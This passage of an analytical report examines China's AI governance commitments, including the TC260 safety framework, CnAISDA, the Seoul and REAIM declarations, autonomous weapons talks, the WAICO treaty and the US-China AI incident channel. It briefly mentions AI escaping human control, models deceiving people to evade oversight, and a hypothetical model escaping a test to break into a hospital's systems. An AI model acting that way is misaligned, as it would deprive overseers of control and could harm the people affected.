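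Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risks mostly in documents with no legal force. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which released the third version on 14 September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025. The committee worked on it under the internet regulator's guidance and with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

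The second version covered risks that the binding rules leave out. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended that developers regularly test whether their models might escape human control. The Future of Life Institute took this version as a sign that the government intended to write national standards on frontier risks.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes further in describing the danger. Its preface warns that AI is starting to speed up its own development through "recursive" self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology could advance beyond their ability to predict and control it. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control, and a new appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The framework also includes safety guidelines for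 model developers. But it calls innovation the "first priority", and the guidelines are not legally binding.

The framework was of some use to Chinese diplomats the day after its release, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI development. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said safeguards were needed to stop AI from getting out of control and pointed to the framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Guo neither endorsed nor rejected a slowdown.

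Voluntary guidance often matters more in China than elsewhere because the state controls subsidies, licences and government contracts, and companies that want them have reason to follow official advice. Guidance can also become a formal standard. The 2024 technical document on chatbot safety started as guidance and became a national standard a year later. The framework may therefore be an early stage of regulation, but after three versions in three years, China does not yet have a binding rule on loss of control.

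### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA has even less power over companies than the committee that wrote the framework. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its address is at Tsinghua, and many of its leading figures come from the university, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan.

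*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that the institute's main job is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, although several of its members run their own tests, some for catastrophic risks. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs the institute, but their exact relationship is unclear.

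This weakens Fu Ying's comparison with foreign institutes. In 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test models in China. AI Frontiers describes the result so far as more a platform for engagement than a system of supervision. Singer and colleagues suspect the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions, though they also think many of CnAISDA's experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

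CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the company commitments that its members launched five months later contained none. The members knew of the idea, which had influential supporters in China. They may have judged that companies would not accept thresholds, or that the government did not yet want companies to accept them.

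### Which promises does anyone enforce?

| Promise | Made in | Does Chinese law enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect data, privacy and computer systems | Mainly AIIA | Largely, under laws from 2017 and 2021 |
| Label AI-generated content | Seoul | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Test models before release | Both | For banned content, discrimination and privacy, but not for catastrophic risks |
| Disclose what a model can and can't do | Both | Partly: companies must state what a service is for |
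| Take precautions with open-source models | AIIA | Mostly not, because the 2023 measures regulate services, not downloads |
| Research frontier risks and share the findings | Both | No |
| Publish a safety framework with thresholds | Seoul | No |
| Stop if a model is too dangerous | Seoul | No, but regulators can block a public launch |

The AIIA commitments on data and cybersecurity added little to companies' existing legal duties. The commitments on open-source models and frontier research did add something, because no law required them, but they are so vague that a company would find them hard to break. The Seoul promises on thresholds are more specific, but the only penalty for breaking them is criticism. Zhipu still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

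China's domestic rules also complicate the claim that it has a pattern of avoiding binding obligations. Beijing regulated generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and it backs its rules with fines and mass inspections. It has imposed binding obligations on AI companies where it sees a threat to its control of information or to social order, but has left catastrophic risk to guidance and voluntary promises.

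That could change, because the alliance's earlier promises became law. Its working groups made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that these formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules took effect in 2022 and 2023, two to three years after the pledge. The AIIA commitments are two years old, so on that timetable it is too early to conclude that Beijing intends to keep them voluntary.

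## Which AI agreements has China stayed out of?

China stayed out of at least five non-binding government texts on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. Two came from the Seoul AI summit, one was a US-led declaration on military AI, and two were the closing documents of conferences on military AI. Most were more specific than similar texts China had accepted. This supports the view that China avoids texts that might require it to give something up, and is evidence against the view that it signs anything for show.

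The table also includes related texts that China accepted or abstained on, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only treaty among them.

| Text | Date | Convener | Subject | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | Feb 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Military AI, in general terms | Endorsed, by press reports |
| Political Declaration | Nov 2023 | United States | Safeguards for military AI | Stayed out |
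| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Cooperation on civilian AI safety | Not at the leaders' meeting |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Thresholds for severe risk | Attended, did not sign |
| Blueprint for Action | Sep 2024 | South Korea | Military AI, including nuclear weapons | Attended, did not endorse |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened Sep 2024 | Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Took no part |
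| Xi–Biden statement | Nov 2024 | China and the United States | Human control over nuclear use | Agreed |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Dec 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control over nuclear command systems | Abstained |
| Pathways to Action | Feb 2026 | Spain | 20 principles for military AI | Attended, did not endorse |

### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in May 2024. It produced two main government texts as well as the companies' Seoul commitments. Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and ministers agreed a longer statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry.

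Only ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration. The UK government lists the countries as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All but the United States itself are American allies or close partners, and China was not at the leaders' meeting, so its absence from the list is weak evidence that it refused to sign.

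The ministers' statement is a better test because China could have signed it. Chinese officials were at the summit, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the European Union, but not China.

The ministers agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe" risk and on guidelines for testing models. The Independent reported that a model might cross a threshold by helping someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by deceiving people to escape their oversight. The ministers didn't set any thresholds or promise to ban a model that crossed one.

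Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 25 signed this statement in Seoul less than seven months later. The exceptions were China, Brazil and Ireland, though Ireland belongs to the European Union, which did sign. The signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so the group China stayed out of was not exclusively Western.

Beijing does not appear to have explained its decision. The thresholds are the most likely obstacle, because they were the main addition to what China had accepted at Bletchley and foreign governments could later use them to judge Chinese models. The AIIA commitments of that December left thresholds out, which fits this explanation. The dispute with Washington over chips is a less convincing explanation, since it was just as heated when China endorsed the Bletchley text.

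### Declarations on military AI

China did accept one early text on military AI, the non-binding Call to Action from the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague in February 2023. Signatories said they would develop and use military AI in line with their "international legal obligations", according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

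Reuters reported at the time that China was among the signatories. A later Reuters story, carried in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, seems to contradict this, saying that about 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the 2023 and 2024 conferences. But only the 2024 document had that name, so the story probably merges the two. RSIS (2026), an international studies school in Singapore, supports the earlier report. It describes the 2026 document as the first from these conferences that neither China nor the United States endorsed.

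The United States proposed its own declaration in The Hague, and Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join. By November 2023, 45 countries had joined, "with China notably absent", according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. The number had reached 47 later that month, Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

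The American text is more demanding than the Call to Action. Under it, military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control", in the version that the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces. It also calls on states to review new systems for legality, test them thoroughly and be able to switch them off. The February draft had also called on states to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped that provision, so that provision can't explain why China stayed out. Beijing may have been unwilling to join a framework that Washington had written and was promoting as its own.

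The second REAIM conference took place in Seoul in September 2024. More than 60 countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, by RSIS's count. China was one of about 30 that attended but did not endorse it. The Blueprint was more detailed than the Call to Action. It said that humans should remain in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover the launch order and much of the work leading up to it.

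At the third conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the Pathways to Action on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, but not China or the United States. It includes Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China. China's refusal was far less unusual here than at the AI summit in Seoul.

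The REAIM (2026) document opens with the benefits of military AI, such as better protection of civilians. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for risk assessments, testing and training. They also encourage countries to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". China could therefore have endorsed the document and still kept its programmes secret.

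*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that several delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for some countries' reluctance. This probably explains the hesitation of American allies better than China's. Geopolitechs describes fears of Western dominance and lost military freedom. It also reports that China's delegate said his country was using military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and promised more exchanges with other countries.

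China has been more comfortable addressing military AI at the UN. In July 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, said China was "in broad support" of plans for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, ABC News reported. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had organised the first two REAIM conferences, led that resolution. The Assembly adopted another on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China isn't among the ten countries the UN lists as opposing it or abstaining, so it probably voted in favour. The resolution required little of China, since it mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

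### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, and China ratified the amended protocol on mines in 1998. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

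In April 2018 China told the talks that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. This was an offer to accept a binding limit on AI, years before Bletchley. But the ban would have applied only to use, leaving countries free to develop and stockpile the weapons. China also defined them very narrowly. Its position paper that month gave them five basic features:

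- lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- no way to stop it: once the weapon starts, nobody can end its mission
- indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of the conditions, situation or target
- evolution: it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected

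Suppose a drone patrols a battlefield, identifies tanks by itself and destroys them, but its operator can call it back. Many supporters of a treaty would want strict rules for it, but it falls outside China's definition because someone can stop it and it distinguishes tanks from other targets.

A Chinese paper of 2022 called autonomous weapons with all five features "unacceptable" and proposed banning them, while only regulating other autonomous weapons. A weapon with all five would be of little use to any army, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and commanders don't want weapons they can't stop. The ban would therefore probably not have deprived China of any weapon it wanted.

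Other governments have also tried to keep the scope narrow. In the 2025 talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict. They pointed out that the expert group's mandate uses the word. Removing it from the description could extend the rules to weapons that injure people or destroy equipment without killing anyone.

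China abstained in December 2023, when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. China therefore voted for the resolution, abstained or did not vote, and in any of these cases it resisted less openly than the United States did.

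The CCW's parties then began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

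According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority supported Schialer's plan, but Russia and the United States weakened it. At about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

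An expert group will now work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide whether it should be binding only after it has been drafted, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Jurist also blames American and Russian opposition for the outcome. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats had blamed the same two countries for problems in September's expert talks.

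None of these accounts lists China among the countries that blocked negotiations, but that isn't evidence that Beijing wanted a treaty. Under the consensus rule, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. In its own papers, which are a better guide to its position, China supports a ban that would cover almost none of the weapons an army might want.

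### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting rather than a treaty or a signed declaration, so these commitments are political and not legally binding.

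Read literally, the promise rules out a system that could decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. It doesn't stop China from using AI to detect incoming missiles, analyse intelligence or recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide might rely almost entirely on an AI system's warning and still count as in control. The statement also doesn't define control or provide any way to check it.

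This promise probably didn't require China to change its plans. There is no public sign that China intended to automate launch decisions, and the Communist Party's leaders have strong reasons to keep that power for themselves. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, whose nuclear passage also covered the steps that inform a launch decision.

A UN vote a year later followed the same pattern. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It says that humans must keep "control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. These systems include the sensors and networks that leaders depend on and the means of ordering a launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military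 Use of AI* warns that false or corrupted data could mislead an AI system and prompt a hasty launch.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against.

China's abstention is consistent with what Xi agreed with Biden, because the resolution covers much more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But it suggests that Beijing isn't ready to extend the principle to the rest of the nuclear command system. China may also have abstained for reasons unrelated to AI. The resolution calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear powers may have disliked its emphasis on disarmament. The Assembly put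 the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

Xi may since have accepted a broader principle. After he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear how much the agreement covers, because Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone attack on a single truck could fall under the first phrase but probably not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

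### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but China has never had a simple way to join it. China did not take part in the negotiations, which included all 46 of the Council's member states, the European Union, and observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*.

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 to the Council's members, the European Union and the non-member states that had helped negotiate it. Any other country can join only after the convention is in force, and only if the Council's governments invite it. Article 31 requires all existing parties to consent to an invitation, so a single party could keep China out.

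The hosts might not have welcomed China at the negotiations either. American officials wanted an agreement among "like-minded democracies", and one of Hoxtell's interviewees described the treaty as a possible tool in the contest with rivals such as China. Several non-member countries outside Europe, including Argentina and Uruguay, did join the talks. China doesn't appear to have asked to join, which is slight evidence that it wasn't interested, but its absence from the list of signatories is hardly evidence of that.

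The convention would also suit China poorly because it requires parties to ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its negotiators exempted national security and most private companies' activities, which would reduce China's obligations, but Chinese courts and police would still have to meet requirements much like those in the civil and political covenant, which China hasn't ratified.

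### What separates the refusals from the endorsements

China has twice endorsed a general text on AI and then declined a more detailed one on much the same subject. Britain convened the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul, and both dealt with the safety of advanced civilian AI. China endorsed the Bletchley text but declined the Seoul text that started work on thresholds. It did the same with the texts from the first two REAIM conferences, which South Korea helped to organise. The subject and organisers stayed much the same within each pair, so the greater detail of the later texts more likely explains China's change of position.

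Whether an agreement covers military AI explains less about China's decision to join. Three of the five agreements China refused concern military AI, but it accepted two others that do, the Call to Action and the statement with Biden. Which country convened the talks doesn't explain much on its own either, since China endorsed texts from Britain and France and co-sponsored an American one at the UN.

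The American resolution is also an exception to the rule about detail, but nobody was going to check whether governments followed it. The Seoul ministers were starting joint work that might produce a standard, in a forum where China had less influence than it has at the UN. Beijing may object less to detailed language than to a process that could lead other governments to judge Chinese AI systems.

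### Would a state that signed for show have refused?

These refusals support one part of the pattern claim. If China endorses general texts and declines more demanding versions, the texts it signs will tend to require little of it. China's proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons also fits, because its terms would have required almost nothing of the Chinese army.

But the refusals suggest that China cares what a text contains before it signs. None of the five texts was legally binding, and all of them left governments a lot of discretion. A government that wanted only the credit could have signed the Seoul ministers' statement along with 25 of its Bletchley partners, then ignored it. China's refusal to sign suggests that it expects even a political promise to restrict it somewhat, which counts against de la Bruyère and Picarsic's charge of bad faith.

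Refusing to sign can also be symbolic, because it lets China present itself as a critic of rules written by Western governments. That could explain why China did not join the American declaration, but it is a less persuasive explanation for the Seoul statement, which several large developing countries signed.

These five texts contained no binding obligations, so China's refusals to join them can't show whether it delays accepting such obligations. The autonomous weapons talks of 2027 and 2028 could show this, but only if Russia and the United States allow a binding protocol.

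## Has China accepted any binding obligation on AI?

China has ratified one binding agreement on AI, the treaty that founds WAICO. The treaty's duties concern running and funding WAICO, and don't limit what China or its companies may build. The treaty also doesn't seem to be in force yet, so China probably has no obligations under it as a party. In September 2026 China and the United States also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Those are political commitments, and neither government has explained exactly what they require.

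### From proposal to ratification

China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Governments signed the founding agreement less than a year later, on 16 July 2026. That is quick for an intergovernmental organisation, which suggests that China brought a draft and other governments changed little of it. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, describes WAICO as multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state".

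Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Thirteen are from Asia, 10 from Africa, 4 from Latin America and 2 from Europe, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards: Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Dominica and Georgia. None of these 37 countries belongs to the European Union or the G7. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

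A founding member has not necessarily accepted the treaty's obligations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the first 29 countries became founding members when they signed, but those countries still have to ratify the treaty. SESEC writes that the next eight "acceded", which would bind them without a separate ratification. But Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the treaty on 31 July. If that is right, those five still have to ratify it too.

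The Standing Committee of China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, 113 days after the signing. Its one-sentence decision contains no reservation. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China, which proposed and hosts the organisation, had been the first country to ratify. He presented this as proof of China's sincerity and firm commitment. The ratification was faster than any China completed among the eleven treaties examined earlier, including that of the Paris Agreement, which took 134 days.

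### The treaty, article by article

The table follows Magliveras's account of the agreement. The last column separates institutional duties, such as paying dues, from substantive limits on AI.

| Article | What it provides | What it requires of China |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes: AI that puts people first and is available to all; cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; a narrower gap in access to AI; joint work on AI's risks | Nothing specific |
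| 3 | Restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions, such as training, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and coordinating rules and standards | Nothing specific: these are tasks for the organisation |
| 5 | Creates a Council and a Secretariat | Institutional |
| 6 | Makes the Council the decision-making body, with an annual full session and an elected chair | Institutional |
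| 7 | Sets the quorum and the voting rule | Institutional: China can lose a vote |
| 9 | Finances the organisation through members' annual contributions and other income | Institutional: China must pay its share |
| 10 | Opens membership to all states, with the Council's approval | Institutional |
| 15 | Brings the agreement into force after three ratifications | Nothing |
| 17 | Lets a member withdraw | Institutional: China must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes |

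These provisions set no substantive limits. Members don't have to test their models, report accidents, restrict exports or stop any kind of research. Article 2 covers AI's risks as a shared purpose, without giving members a standard to meet. China could therefore carry out the whole agreement without changing any of its rules for DeepSeek or Alibaba. The organisation also covers only civilian AI, which excludes the Chinese army's work.

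WAICO members' clearest duty is to pay an annual contribution, which the Council will set on a scale based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. The Union has ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries, and members in higher classes pay more. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also raise money from governments, companies, individuals and its own projects, but the Council must approve any donation, and a donor's money may not distort the organisation's purposes. China's contribution will depend on a budget that the Council has yet to adopt, but it is unlikely to be a serious burden for a country of China's size. As the host, China will probably also have to grant the organisation and its staff the usual legal privileges.

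Article 2 of the treaty refers to an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI. This closely resembles wording in China's 2024 UN resolution that its ambassador used against American investment limits. The idea carries more legal weight in a treaty than in the resolution, which is a recommendation, but China can't use the treaty to hold the United States to it because the United States isn't a member.

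### How the Council votes

Article 7 requires the Council to decide by consensus. If members have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, they can vote, and a proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting". A session is valid only if at least two-thirds of all members are present.

Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 have to attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13.33, so a proposal needs 14 votes. With three members, two have to attend. If only two attend, both must vote in favour, because two-thirds of two is 1.33.

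| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for the organisation of 29 and one for the organisation of three. He seems to have rounded down, since 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one out of two is half.

His warning that one country might decide alone could still come true if WAICO's Council treats members that abstain as not voting, as many international bodies do. Under that rule, if only two of three members attended, one could abstain and the other could pass a proposal by itself. In the organisation of 29, if 8 of the 20 members present abstained, 8 of the remaining 12 votes would be enough.

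The voting rule gives China no veto. If all 38 founding members ratified and voted, 26 could outvote the rest, and China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. In an organisation of three, the other two could outvote it. China has therefore agreed to a body whose rules allow decisions against its wishes, though this is unlikely to happen often. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so they have good reason to stay on good terms with China, which is offering to supply them.

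### Could the Council bind its members?

The Council can almost certainly bind its members to pay financial contributions, because Article 9 gives it the job of setting them. Its power to adopt binding rules on AI itself is much more doubtful.

Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could produce "hard law", perhaps as binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. But he doesn't cite an article that would give the Council this power. The functions he lists are to align, coordinate, promote and share, which describe helping governments agree rather than giving them orders.

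An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, explicitly or by clear implication. The UN Security Council can bind governments because Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. Without a similar clause, a WAICO safety standard would most likely be a recommendation. To make one binding, governments would probably have to amend the WAICO agreement or negotiate a separate treaty, and China could then decide whether to join.

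Suppose all 38 founding members had joined and 26 of them voted to require biological weapons tests for every advanced model before its release. If China had voted against the rule, it could argue that the Council had exceeded its powers and, if it lost that argument, leave with a year's notice. The agreement therefore exposes China to very little risk of a limit it doesn't want.

WAICO's standards may have more practical effect on its poorer members. A country that gets its models, training and technical rules from one supplier may end up following that supplier's standards even if they are not legally binding. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards. The latter would constrain other members far more than it would China.

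### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement doesn't appear to have entered into force. It needs three ratifications, and on 9 November Guo still described China's as the first. He said China was working to get the organisation running. No other member appears to have announced a ratification since.

China may also still have to deposit its instrument of ratification, since the Standing Committee's decision does not mention a deposit. So China has ratified the agreement under its own procedures, but it is probably too early to say that the agreement binds it.

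This is likely to change soon, since only 2 of the other 37 founding members have to follow. Magliveras thinks the organisers chose the lowest possible threshold so that WAICO could start early. He sees a danger that it could open with three members and fail to attract many more, and that some might then withdraw.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Separately, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, even talks without obligations could require a sacrifice from Beijing, since its officials would have to reveal something to take part.

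The incident channel was an American idea. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept American limits on chip exports out of the talks. China accepted the idea within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, and there is no sign that the US eased those limits in return.

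The governments published separate texts, which differ slightly. The table uses the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits" | "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
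| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, doesn't use it. The difference in dates is also small. Read literally, the American wording would allow a meeting before November, while the Chinese wording commits both sides to one in November.

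Each text therefore commits its government to talk, to meet again by the end of November, and to set up a channel. Neither requires a government to report anything. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

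For example, a Chinese company's model might escape from a test and break into an American hospital's computers. With the channel in place, officials in Beijing would know whom to call, but the published texts wouldn't require them to call or to let American experts examine the model. They could wait until they had worked out what went wrong, and by then the warning might be of little use.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which it resembles in its equipment but not in the rules around it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that obliged each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. China and the United States have signed no such agreement for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that at the same summit they agreed to sign a memorandum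 on crisis communication between their armed forces. Neither of the quoted AI texts mentions a document to sign, so the channel has a less formal basis than the military arrangement.

Beijing avoided presenting the dialogue as a change of policy. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country mechanism was closer to the American approach than to China's. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance but China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

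### The round due in November

The two sides called the November meeting the "next" one because they had already held a first dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but did not say what the officials had discussed.

The hard questions were left for November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests three directions for the talks:

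- agreeing what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control
- deciding which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report them
- bringing more countries into the discussion

The second of these, a deadline for reports with consequences for missing it, goes well beyond the September texts and would be close to a binding obligation. The article is a commentary rather than an official proposal, but an outlet so close to the state probably wouldn't raise the idea if Beijing had ruled it out.

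Bessent described a similar agenda on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

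It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave no date and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the ministry. On 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published any results.

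The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account doesn't mention a dialogue round, the incident channel or a new agreement on AI.

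Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology. Undefined guardrails can't bind anyone, and only the American side has described these as agreed. The same is true of the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent announced after the meeting.

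If the November round didn't happen, either government could have been responsible. The United States had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China three days before the leaders met. Missing the round would break a minor promise that both governments had made and set a date for.

Abiri calls the dialogue a good first step but points out that incident reports are useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. China already requires some tests before a public launch, so a shared rule on release might add little to its obligations unless the rule also covered catastrophic risks.

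### How much the quick ratification counts

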